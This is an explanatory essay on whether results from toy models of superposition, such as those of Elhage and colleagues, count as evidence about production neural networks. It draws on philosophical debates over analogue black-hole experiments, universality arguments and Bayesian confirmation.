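# When Toy Models of Superposition Support Conclusions About Real Neural Networks

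## Superposition, toy settings and the gap to production models

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity, study superposition mostly in very small networks trained on synthetic data. In these toy settings, the experimenter chooses the features and can check every result against them. But the conclusions that matter are about production models, such as large language models, which are trained on natural data for real use and whose true features nobody knows. Applying a toy result to a production model therefore requires a further argument, and people disagree about what would make that argument good.

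### Features, directions and interference

A layer turns each input into a list of m numbers, called an activation vector, which is a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Under the standard assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. For a French text about music, the sum includes the French direction and the music direction.

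Reading a feature back means measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m such directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, and a reading along the French direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference.

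Interference can be worth tolerating for two reasons. First, the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension m, for a fixed small overlap. Second, many features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs, so they are seldom active together and seldom interfere. For example, very few passages of text mention any particular person. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, gives the number of dimensions needed. If at most k of n possible features are active at once, that number grows only as k log(n/k) for a suitable encoding, provided that the decoder can solve an optimisation problem for each input.

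Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, but such neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a counterexample in which two neurons represent two features, one each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere.

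### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network whose features they knew, so that they could demonstrate superposition beyond doubt. They assumed that the features of real data are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and vary in importance.

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments the features fire independently of one another and all have the same sparsity. The network compresses the n features into a hidden vector h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

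h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so after training the experimenter can read every feature direction straight off the weights. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading back. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature that it does not store, and a negative bias also removes small amounts of positive interference. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

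L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Superposition in this model depends on the ReLU. If one takes it out, the best the network can do is to store the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis would. For the linear network the loss has, roughly, the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the penalty for interference, and it grows with every overlap between directions, whether positive or negative. In the linear network, storing more than m features never lowers the total loss.

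The ReLU changes the second sum. Suppose only one feature is active and its direction overlaps negatively with that of an absent feature. The reading for the absent feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss in this case. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but as S approaches 1 those inputs become so rare that inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss.

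### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number, h. The first feature has weight +1 and the second has weight −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The model's output is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is 1 with probability 0.05, independently of the other.

| Features present | Share of inputs | h | Reading |
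|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | (0, 0), correct |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | (1, 0), correct |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | (0, 1), correct |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | (0, 0), both lost |

Exactly one feature fires on 9.5% of inputs, and its value can then be read exactly. Both fire on 0.25% of inputs, and they cancel. With graded values, they cancel completely only if the values are equal. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5, so the stronger feature reads too low and the weaker one reads as zero.

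Shi and colleagues calculate that this code has an expected squared error of 2p² for a firing probability p, which is 0.005 here. Keeping the dimension for the first feature and always answering zero for the second gives an error of p, or 0.05. Answering with the second feature's average value instead of zero only lowers the error to 0.0475. For features this rare, sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of nearly ten.

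Shi and colleagues also show that how well a feature can be recovered depends on the decoder. The ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature at p = 0.05, and for more as the features become rarer. The best linear readout of the same hidden number accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are. A linear probe, a linear predictor fitted to activations, could therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer stores quite well. Anyone claiming that a layer holds a feature needs to state what kind of decoder is allowed.

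### What training produced

Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature network over a range of sparsities, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on these two settings, the trained network left out the second feature, represented only that feature, or represented both in the +1 and −1 arrangement. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. They calculated the loss for each arrangement and found that the loss curves cross as the settings change, so a different arrangement then has the lowest loss. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without the bias and found another arrangement when sparsity is low and both features are important. In it, both weights settle near +0.71, and the hidden number mixes the two features. He also found that some of the changes between solutions are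 gradual.

With five features of graded importance and two dimensions, the trained networks passed through these stages:

- with dense features, the two most important ones each had a dedicated dimension and the network dropped the other three;
- at 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs (two features pointing in exactly opposite directions along one line), and the fifth was still missing;
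- at 90% sparsity, all five features were present, arranged as a pentagon.

Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions behaved much like networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions. In both, the less important features began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

Elhage and colleagues then gave 400 features equal importance and equal sparsity in a model with 30 dimensions. They calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied, which is its squared length divided by the sum of the squared projections of all features onto its direction. The fraction is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 0 for a dropped feature. The values in between clustered at a few fractions rather than varying smoothly with sparsity, and they matched each of these fractions to a geometric shape.

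| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large network contained many of these shapes in subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interfered only with others in its own shape. Features that tend to fire together distort this pattern.

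A last set of experiments trained the network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features, rather than only store its input, using 40 hidden ReLU neurons. The obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. Every neuron served a single feature when features were dense, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active on one input in a thousand. At intermediate sparsities, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, a mixture researchers also see in real vision and language models.

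### What the toy model leaves open

Elhage and colleagues ended their summary of results by warning that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of polysemantic and single-feature neurons, and perhaps a link they had found to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They were much less sure about the geometry and how it develops during training. They found the shapes almost "too elegant to be true" and thought the geometry was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

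Work on other toy models supports the doubt about geometry. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the first experiments and found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension looked quite different under other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a quadratic loss in which the features tend to form one large shared block, whereas those in the original network form many small shapes.

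Whether a toy model represents every feature can also depend on its width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original architecture with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks the features still split into two groups, one with directions of similar length and one with almost no direction, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Both kinds of network store more features than they have dimensions, so both are in superposition, but only the wider networks represent every feature. Deciding which kind a production model resembles would require values for E and n, and therefore a count of its features.

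### Sparse autoencoders and the missing answer key

Researchers mostly estimate the features of a production model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. It is trained to rebuild h accurately, with a penalty or limit on the number of latents active at a time. Researchers hope that if the layer holds a sparse sum of feature directions, each latent's learned direction will match one of them. In a toy setting, the experimenter can test this by comparing the learned directions with the true ones.

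In a production model, there are no known features to compare a sparse autoencoder's latents with. A researcher can read the texts on which a latent is active and label it "French", but that label describes the latent, and the network itself may divide its inputs differently. The number of latents is not a count of the network's features either, because the researcher sets it in advance. One sparse autoencoder for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were in use, according to Shi and colleagues. They call these units "latents" because it has yet to be established whether they are features.

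The same obstacle makes superposition itself hard to measure in real models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports exact measurements in a toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and notes that such measurements are impossible in real models because they require a known list of the true features. Researchers instead use indirect scores, such as how well a latent detects a named concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests whether higher values on several of these scores go with better feature recovery, but it also relies on a toy setting, a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features.

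### Six levels of claim about a feature

"The model has a feature for French" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a stated predictor that does not use them.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the value of the feature to within a stated error.
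3. Identification: the feature directions themselves can be recovered from samples of the activations, apart from their order, sign and scale.
4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when a reconstruction takes the place of the original activations.
5. Causal deployment: removing or changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the claimed route.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts what the model would do, inside and out, under changes that played no part in fitting it.

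Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A decoder may recover a feature's values even though several sets of directions would explain the activations equally well, so it meets level 2 but not level 3. A reconstruction may preserve behaviour but use a different computation, so it meets level 4 but not level 6.

Shi and colleagues cite a study of the Pythia family of language models that found single neurons detecting French text. Deleting one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The neuron in the larger model still detects French, so a claim at level 1 holds. There is much weaker evidence for a claim at level 5, that the model depends on this neuron to handle French.

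In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter can check identification by looking at the columns of W. In a production model, researchers can test the first two levels for any property they can name and label in advance, and they can test the fourth and fifth with interventions. The lack of a known set of true features causes the most difficulty for identification, which is also the level at which toy experiments are most informative about their own networks. Anyone who uses a toy result to support a claim about a production model should therefore state the level of that claim.

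### Source, target and two kinds of validity

Researchers experiment on one system, the source, to draw conclusions about another, the target. Here the source is a toy network or a synthetic data generator, and the target is a production model.

An experiment has internal validity if its results support the experimenter's conclusions about the source, the system actually used. The basic results of Elhage and colleagues do well by this standard, because researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the main experiments. Knowing a toy network's features makes internal validity easier to check but does not guarantee it, since an experimenter can still misread why the network performs as it does.

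A toy result has external validity if it also holds for other systems. Repeating the same toy experiment cannot show this, however many groups do it. Shi and colleagues argue that a test of feature recovery on synthetic data establishes recovery only for the chosen generator. Applying the conclusion to a trained network requires checking the network's own representation and its feature law, the joint probability distribution that determines how often features fire, how strongly, and which ones fire together. Both are unknown in a production model, so the check seems to require the knowledge that the toy experiment was meant to replace.

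Philosophers have written about this difficulty in research on black holes, laboratory rats and welfare programmes. They did not apply their accounts to neural networks, but doing so yields three views. Supporters of transfer by shared structure hold that a toy result can count as evidence about a production model if there is independent reason to think that the phenomenon does not depend on the details in which the two differ. Sceptics reply that a toy result can suggest hypotheses and show what is possible, but cannot confirm a claim about a production model if the similarity between the two is only assumed. A third view, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Steel's comparative process tracing, holds that the inference is justified once researchers have compared the two systems at the stages of the mechanism where they are most likely to differ and found them relevantly alike.

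## The case for transfer by shared structure

Physicists cannot examine the black holes they study, but they can build a small system in the laboratory that obeys the same equations. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, so supporters of transfer by shared structure can draw on philosophers' defence of this practice.

In 1975, Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole emits thermal radiation at a temperature of ħκ/2π. Here κ is the surface gravity, which measures the pull of gravity at the black hole's edge, or horizon, and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. Most theoretical physicists believe the prediction, but nobody can test it directly. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the radiation would be about a hundred million times colder than the microwave background that fills the sky, according to Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*

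### A black hole for sound

In 1981, the physicist William Unruh proposed a fluid substitute for a black hole. The fluid speeds up as it flows inward. Beyond the point where it moves faster than sound, it carries every sound wave inward, so no sound can escape. Unruh called this system a dumb hole, in the sense of "mute".

The equation for sound in this fluid has the same form as the equation for a field near a black hole. The black hole equation contains the term c² − 2GM/r, where c is the speed of light, G the gravitational constant, M the mass and r the distance from the centre. The fluid equation has c² − v² in the same place, where c is now the speed of sound and v the speed of the flow. Each term is zero at the horizon. Unruh could therefore repeat Hawking's calculation with sound in place of light, and he predicted that a dumb hole emits thermal sound at a temperature proportional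 to how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon.

In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer of the Technion reported observing Hawking radiation in a laboratory analogue of a black hole. He used a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum fluid, and swept a sharp step in energy through it to create a horizon. Hawking's theory predicts that particles appear in entangled pairs, one on each side of the horizon. Steinhauer looked for matching density changes on the two sides across 4,600 runs and found correlations strong enough to indicate entanglement. Nobody could make this measurement on a real black hole, because one member of each pair is trapped inside.

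Thébault thought it reasonable to call this the first conclusive observation of quantum Hawking radiation in an analogue system. Others were less sure at the time, but *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the reproduction of Hawking radiation among the main achievements of analogue experiments. It is harder to say whether such an experiment is evidence about black holes.

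### Why the same equations are not enough

Even supporters agree that matching equations cannot settle this. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) point out that the two models rest on different background assumptions, one set about curved spacetime and the other about a smooth fluid. Evidence for the fluid assumptions gives no reason to accept the spacetime ones. Systems with nothing else in common can share an equation. For example, researchers have applied ideas from quantum mechanics to financial transactions, but market prices are not evidence about electrons.

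Supporters justify the transfer by pointing to a weakness that the black hole and fluid calculations share. Waves that escape from near a black hole's horizon are stretched enormously on the way out, so the calculation traces them back to wavelengths far shorter than the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), where physicists expect its equations to fail. Physicists call this the trans-Planckian problem. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes Unruh's estimate that radiation leaving one second after a black hole of the Sun's mass forms would have original frequencies corresponding to energies e to the power of 100,000 times that of the whole universe. The fluid calculation has the same flaw, because it traces sound waves back to wavelengths shorter than the distance between molecules, where the fluid is no longer smooth.

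Both calculations would be justified by the assumption that physics at extremely short wavelengths has no significant effect on the radiation. The smooth description of a fluid certainly breaks down at those wavelengths, because fluids consist of atoms. If the radiation appears in a fluid anyway, that supports the general assumption, which in turn supports Hawking's prediction. *The case for black hole thermodynamics, Part I* (2017) therefore treats the laboratory results as empirical evidence that the trans-Planckian problem is harmless.

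In Quanta Magazine's *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?*, the philosopher Stephan Hartmann compares this to inference from a common cause. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease although neither causes the other. The inference depends on the common cause, because yellow fingers would not be evidence of heart disease if smoking did not cause both.

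### The universality argument

A universality argument gives a reason to believe in the common assumption before any experiment. It aims to show that a phenomenon does not depend on the details in which the systems differ. The main one for Hawking radiation comes from Unruh and Schützhold, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*. It works as follows:

1. At long wavelengths, the frequency ω of a wave and its wavenumber k (which is larger for shorter wavelengths) satisfy (ω + vk)² = k², in units where the wave speed is 1.
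2. Nobody knows how this relation changes at very short wavelengths, so Unruh and Schützhold subtract an unspecified function F(k) from the right-hand side. F is negligible at long wavelengths and stands for whatever the unknown physics does at short ones.
3. They solve the equation near the horizon. The outgoing wave turns out to be a mixture of two incoming short waves, with strengths α and β.
4. The ratio of the strengths is |β|/|α| = e^(−πω/κ). F does not appear in it.
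5. This ratio gives an average of 1/(e^(2πω/κ) − 1) particles at frequency ω, which is the thermal spectrum that Hawking found.

The ratio comes from the horizon itself, so to a first approximation the short-wavelength physics makes no difference. F must meet some conditions, such as being a smooth function of a certain kind and still being noticeable at the shortest wavelengths.

Unruh and Schützhold then looked for more general conditions under which the result would hold, and proposed three. If the short-wavelength physics singles out a frame of reference, it must be that of an observer falling freely into the hole. The short waves must start in their ground state, the state of lowest energy, in that frame. And the short-wavelength physics must be much faster than any change in the surroundings, so that the waves stay in the ground state until they leave the short-wavelength regime.

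Unruh and Schützhold also found plausible cases that break these conditions. If the short waves interact with something at rest relative to the black hole, some of them can grow, as wind raises waves on water, and the spectrum is no longer thermal. The same can happen if frequency falls again at large wavenumbers, because slow changes far from the hole can then excite very short waves. They concluded that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation is still an open question. *UV Dispersive Effects on Hawking Radiation* (2023) similarly reports that the radiation survived changes that kept frequency rising steadily with wavenumber, but that some relations that rise and fall altered it significantly.

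In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2017) nonetheless argued that experiments on dumb holes could confirm Hawking's prediction. They relied on the matching form of the two models, a universality argument, and detection of the effect in several kinds of analogue system.

Their position has parallels in conventional experiments. To learn how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat, researchers squeeze iron samples in a diamond press and heat them with a laser. Because nobody can reach the core, they need an argument that the sample behaves like it. Thébault holds that nearly every experiment needs such an argument for external validity, and that a universality argument could provide one for dumb holes. He admits that external validity is usually established in a very different way, and recommends treating the universality argument sceptically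 for now.

### A probabilistic model of the inference

Dardashti and colleagues turned the argument into a model in which each statement has a probability. It has four statements:

- X: the shared assumption holds. In the Hawking case, physics at extremely short wavelengths does not significantly affect the radiation.
- A: the model of the source is adequate, meaning that it describes the source accurately enough within its intended range.
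- M: the model of the target is adequate in the same sense.
- E: the experiment on the source gives the predicted result.

X affects the probability of both A and M, and A affects the probability of E. There is no direct connection between source and target, so E can affect belief in M only through X. In this framework, E confirms M if learning E makes M more probable. The increase is

P(M|E) − P(M) = [x(1 − x)/P(E)] × [P(A|X) − P(A|not X)] × [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not X)]

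where x is the initial probability of X. Dardashti and colleagues prove three results from this model.

**Confirmation is possible.** The increase is above zero if X is neither certain nor impossible, X makes both models more likely to be adequate, and the adequacy of the source model makes the predicted result more likely. If any of the differences in brackets is zero, the experiment provides no evidence about the target. Matching equations do not appear in the formula and only help researchers find a universality argument and identify what in the target corresponds to the measurement.

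Each new kind of source that gives the predicted result raises the probability of M, but never above P(M|X). Once X is practically certain, further sources add almost no support, and M may still be false for reasons unrelated to X. In one of the paper's examples, three or four successful kinds of source are enough to come close to the limit if the initial probability of X is above 0.5. Thébault suggested that a varied set of analogue experiments might one day give conclusive support, but under the model this is possible only if M is nearly certain given X.

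The more confident researchers already are in the source model, the less a successful experiment raises the probability of M. Physicists understand Bose-Einstein condensates better than superfluid helium-3, so, other things being equal, they would learn more about black holes from a successful experiment on helium-3.

The model takes the probabilities as inputs, so it cannot show whether a universality argument is good. Sceptics object that giving X a fairly high probability already assumes too much about the target.

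### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Dardashti and colleagues. Suppose that X has a probability of 0.5. The source model is adequate with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false. The target model is adequate with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false, so the initial probability that it is adequate is 0.5. The predicted result occurs with probability 0.95 if the source model is adequate and 0.1 if it is not.

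If X is true, the chance of seeing the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. If X is false, it is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355. Seeing the result therefore raises the probability of X to 0.865/(0.865 + 0.355), or about 0.71. Belief in the target becomes 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, which is about 0.63. Further kinds of source with the same probabilities have these effects:

| Successful kinds of source | Belief in X | Belief in the target |
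|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Repeating the same experiment raises belief in the target much less than succeeding with a second kind of source. Endless successful repetitions could at best make it certain that the source model is adequate, which would raise belief in the target to 0.65. A single success with a second kind of source raises it to 0.71.

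A failed prediction would change belief in the target more than a successful one would, lowering it from 0.50 to about 0.30.

Now suppose the source model was almost sure to be adequate anyway, with probability 0.95 if X is true and 0.93 if it is false. Because the result is about equally likely in both cases, seeing it raises belief in the target only from 0.50 to about 0.503. It would take about 47 successful sources like this to match one of the original kind.

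Trusting the source model more does not by itself weaken an experiment as evidence about the target. If the original figure of 0.9 rises to 0.99 and the 0.3 stays the same, researchers trust the source model more, and a success raises their belief in the target slightly further, to 0.64. An experiment loses its value as evidence about the target when researchers would expect it to succeed even if X were false.

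### The lesson for a toy network

The physicists and philosophers in this debate did not write about neural networks, so what follows extends their account to a new case. The source is now a toy network, and the target is a production model. A and M are the claims that the toy account of superposition adequately describes each network. X is the claim that superposition does not depend on the details in which the two networks differ.

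The basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues seems to have been almost certain to show superposition. They chose conditions that favour it, and in the two-feature case its advantage can be calculated by hand. Even a researcher who thought that production models work quite differently would have expected this result, so it should barely change anyone's belief about production models. The result was still valuable because it proved that superposition can occur in a trained network.

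Some of the toy-model findings were less predictable, including the pentagons and other regular shapes. But a surprising result is evidence for a claim about production models only if it is more likely to appear in the toy network when the claim is true than when it is false. If the shapes appear because the toy features are equally important and fire independently, they are about equally likely either way.

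A toy experiment can be more informative if it is designed so that superposition could realistically disappear. For example, a researcher could take the feature frequencies from real text, or train the network to predict something rather than reconstruct its input. If superposition depended on the original choices, it should disappear in some of these networks, so finding it in all of them would be evidence for X. Its disappearance would also be informative, as it was in the numerical example.

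The model also affects how to count toy results. Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main experiments, which made it more certain that the account is right about the toy network. In the example, that kind of gain stopped at 0.65. A network with a different loss or architecture is closer to a new kind of source, but the table still assumes that the sources share no other important assumption. Nautilus reported a similar worry about dumb holes, that treating a medium as smooth might be safe for all fluids but fail for spacetime. Likewise, a superposition result might hold in every toy network with independent features but fail in a model whose features tend to occur together.

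### What a universality argument for superposition would have to prove

With no reason to believe X, even well-designed toy experiments would have little force. In physics, a universality argument supplies that reason. An equivalent for superposition would have to show that the result survives five kinds of change:

| Detail | In the basic toy model | What the argument would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
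| Feature law | Independent features, all equally sparse | Features of very different frequency, many of which occur together |
| Loss | Squared error in rebuilding the features | Error in predicting the next piece of text |
| Activation function | ReLU on the output | The various functions that language models use |
| Width | Up to a few dozen dimensions | Thousands of dimensions |
| Architecture | One compression step, reversed with the same weights | Many layers, with attention passing information between words |

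Gryb and colleagues offer criteria for judging such an argument. They distinguish robustness, where a phenomenon survives changes in the microscopic details of one type of system, from universality, where it occurs across different types. For superposition, changing the feature law within one architecture would test robustness, and moving to another architecture would test universality. A good argument should do well on both criteria. It should also apply to realistic systems as well as idealised ones, cover many measurable quantities, and have experimental support in several types of system. The reasons for robustness should also be consistent with the reasons for universality, a requirement Gryb and colleagues call integration.

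Their standard is the physicist Kenneth Wilson's theory of phase transitions. Near certain transitions, fluids and magnets follow the same laws even though they are made of different things. Wilson's method repeatedly averages over the smallest scales and tracks how the equations change. The effects of most details shrink towards zero, and only a few features still matter, such as the number of spatial dimensions and the system's symmetries. The same calculation explains why the details of one magnet do not matter and why a magnet can behave like a fluid. Experiments agree with the numbers it predicts.

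Gryb and colleagues find that none of the arguments for Hawking radiation reaches this standard. They consider Unruh and Schützhold's approach the most physically plausible, because it keeps the main physical features of real black holes while trying to deal with part of the trans-Planckian problem. It also applies to many kinds of system and has some experimental support. But it allows for only a narrow range of the effects that quantum gravity might have on a black hole. Supporters of transfer therefore have one very successful model in Wilson's theory, but the case for Hawking radiation, which is the example closest to their own situation, is much weaker.

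A universality argument must also specify which properties are supposed to stay the same. Gryb and colleagues require only that the spectrum of the radiation stay thermal, not that it stay exactly the same. The equivalent for superposition might be the claim that it occurs in trained layers, whatever its geometry. An argument that the exact geometry is universal is unlikely to succeed, because the geometry already changes with the loss and the data in toy networks.

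Parts of an argument for the bare claim already exist. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Neither this fact nor the results of compressed sensing depend on what a network is for or which loss trained it, but they show only that a layer could use superposition. A universality argument would have to prove that training produces superposition for a stated range of losses, activation functions and architectures. The range must exclude some networks, because the linear version of the toy model gains nothing from superposition. The argument would also have to show how the result changes with width. Guo and colleagues found that narrow toy networks leave out some features and that wider ones represent them all, so "superposition occurs" and "every feature is represented" would need separate proofs.

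Even a complete proof would not show that its conditions hold in the target. In *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) raise this objection to the original argument about dumb holes. Unruh and Schützhold's theorem would support Hawking's prediction if there were independent evidence that its three conditions hold for black holes, but there is none. In *Putting theory in its place*, Field (2021) argues more generally that a universality argument is relevant to a system only if researchers know enough about the system's microscopic structure or can test its large-scale behaviour.

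Here neural networks are a much better case than black holes. The engineers who build a production model know its loss, activation functions, width and architecture exactly. They can read every weight, record every activation, and change either to see the effect. Toy and production models also have more in common than equations, since both are networks of simple numerical units adjusted step by step to reduce an error. Nappo and Cangiotti think that dumb holes are informative about black holes because of physical similarities of this kind rather than universality theorems.

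The feature law is the only one of the five details in the table that is unknown in the target. Supporters could leave it unspecified and prove the result for every feature law that meets a few conditions, as Unruh and Schützhold did with short-wavelength physics. Researchers would then need only evidence that a model meets those conditions, not a full list of its features.

The two-feature network shows that the conditions could not be trivial. Its code works because the two features seldom fire together. If they always fired together with equal strength, the hidden number would always be zero and both features would be lost. The network would have a lower loss if both features had the same direction, and the layer would then in effect store one feature instead of two. Any universality argument for superposition would have to exclude such feature distributions, and anyone who applied it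 to a language model would need evidence that the model's features do not follow one.

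## The case that toy results cannot confirm claims about production models

Nobody has shown that real black holes meet Unruh and Schützhold's conditions, or that a language model's features meet the conditions a universality argument for superposition would need. Sceptics think this gap is fatal because a result from the source can count as evidence about an inaccessible target only if researchers already assume what they want to support. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019) developed this argument for black holes in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*.

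### Experiments with an inaccessible target

Physicists often treat systems made of different materials as the same kind of system if the same equations describe them for the purpose at hand. An experiment on vortices in water can be informative about vortices in air or liquid helium, because the Navier-Stokes equation describes all three. A pendulum and a circuit with a coil and a capacitor are both simple harmonic oscillators, so a demonstration of resonance in one applies to the other. Crowther and colleagues therefore reject the idea that dumb-hole experiments differ from ordinary ones because a fluid and a black hole are different things that share an equation.

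Physicists can check that the pendulum and the circuit both follow the equation, but they cannot make the same check on a black hole. Crowther and colleagues therefore define an analogue experiment as one whose target is inaccessible. Researchers conjecture that the source and the target are the same kind of system, but they cannot examine the target under the conditions that would settle whether they are. If astronomers one day detected Hawking radiation from a black hole, experiments on dumb holes would become conventional experiments and could confirm further claims about black holes.

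### The circularity objection

The argument has four steps:

1. A result from the source is evidence about the target only if both belong to the same class of system, as far as the phenomenon is concerned.
2. They belong to the same class only if the modelling framework that researchers use for the target describes it accurately. For black holes, the framework is quantum field theory in curved spacetime, together with the assumption that unknown short-wavelength physics makes no difference.
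3. Hawking radiation follows from this framework, and nobody knows whether the framework describes real black holes. Physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to find out.
4. Anyone who treats the laboratory result as evidence that black holes radiate has therefore assumed what they set out to show.

Crowther and colleagues see no such problem for the laboratory systems, because physicists have tested their theories of fluids and condensates on systems just like the ones in these experiments. The evidence for the black hole framework is much weaker. Apart from Hawking radiation, its main specific prediction concerns the pattern of slight density variations in the early universe. Measurements fit that prediction, but the prediction also depends on the disputed theory of cosmic inflation. A rival theory makes the same measurable predictions without using the framework.

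Crowther and colleagues argue that universality arguments do not justify extending results from a model to the system it represents. Unruh and Schützhold's argument requires a preferred frame of reference at very short wavelengths, which would break a basic symmetry of relativity. Conventional experiments suggest this violation is unlikely.

Crowther and colleagues argue that analogue experiments can support the claim that anything the framework accurately describes will emit Hawking radiation, but not the claim that actual black holes emit it.

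Their distinction also applies to neural networks, although their paper is about something else. If a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features of a toy network, this supports the claim that the method works on layers of that kind. Concluding that it has also found a language model's true features requires the linear representation hypothesis and an assumption about the feature law, both of which are in question.

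The objection also applies to the Bayesian model of Dardashti and colleagues, in which a shared assumption links the source to the target. Crowther and colleagues say that including this link already presupposes, as a matter of probability, that black holes are the right kind of system. They compare the problem to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that any system with a certain functional design is conscious, while a dualist gives this claim a probability of 1%. If observing conscious humans supports the functionalist's claim, enough observations should persuade the dualist that the population of China, taken as a single system, could be conscious. The dualist will reply that observing humans does not address that question.

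How much an experiment on the source can confirm about the target depends on whether the two rest on one shared assumption or on two separate ones. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for the Bayesian model, one successful experiment raised belief in the target from 0.50 to 0.63. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance that fluids and black holes rest on the same assumption, and that the two cases are otherwise independent. The same success then raises belief in the target to only about 0.51, and even endless successes with new kinds of fluid raise it to only 0.53. Experiments on fluids cannot change the 10% figure, because their results would be equally likely whether or not black holes shared the assumption.

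### Does the objection undo ordinary induction?

Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the objection would rule out all inductive reasoning. An argument begs the question if its conclusion is among its premises, but the conclusion of an inductive argument always goes beyond its premises. Supporters of analogue experiments need to assume only that Hawking's model might be right, and all learning from evidence requires an assumption of this kind. In Bayesian terms, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Someone who has seen a white raven, for example, will not come to believe that all ravens are black, however many black ones they see afterwards.

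This reply answers the charge that supporters must assume the framework is accurate, since they need only give it some probability. Crowther and colleagues accept that the Bayesian version makes a weaker assumption, but say it also yields a weaker conclusion. Confirmation, however, requires both a non-zero probability and evidence that bears on the hypothesis. A physicist could think black holes may well radiate and still see no reason why the behaviour of a fluid should make this more likely.

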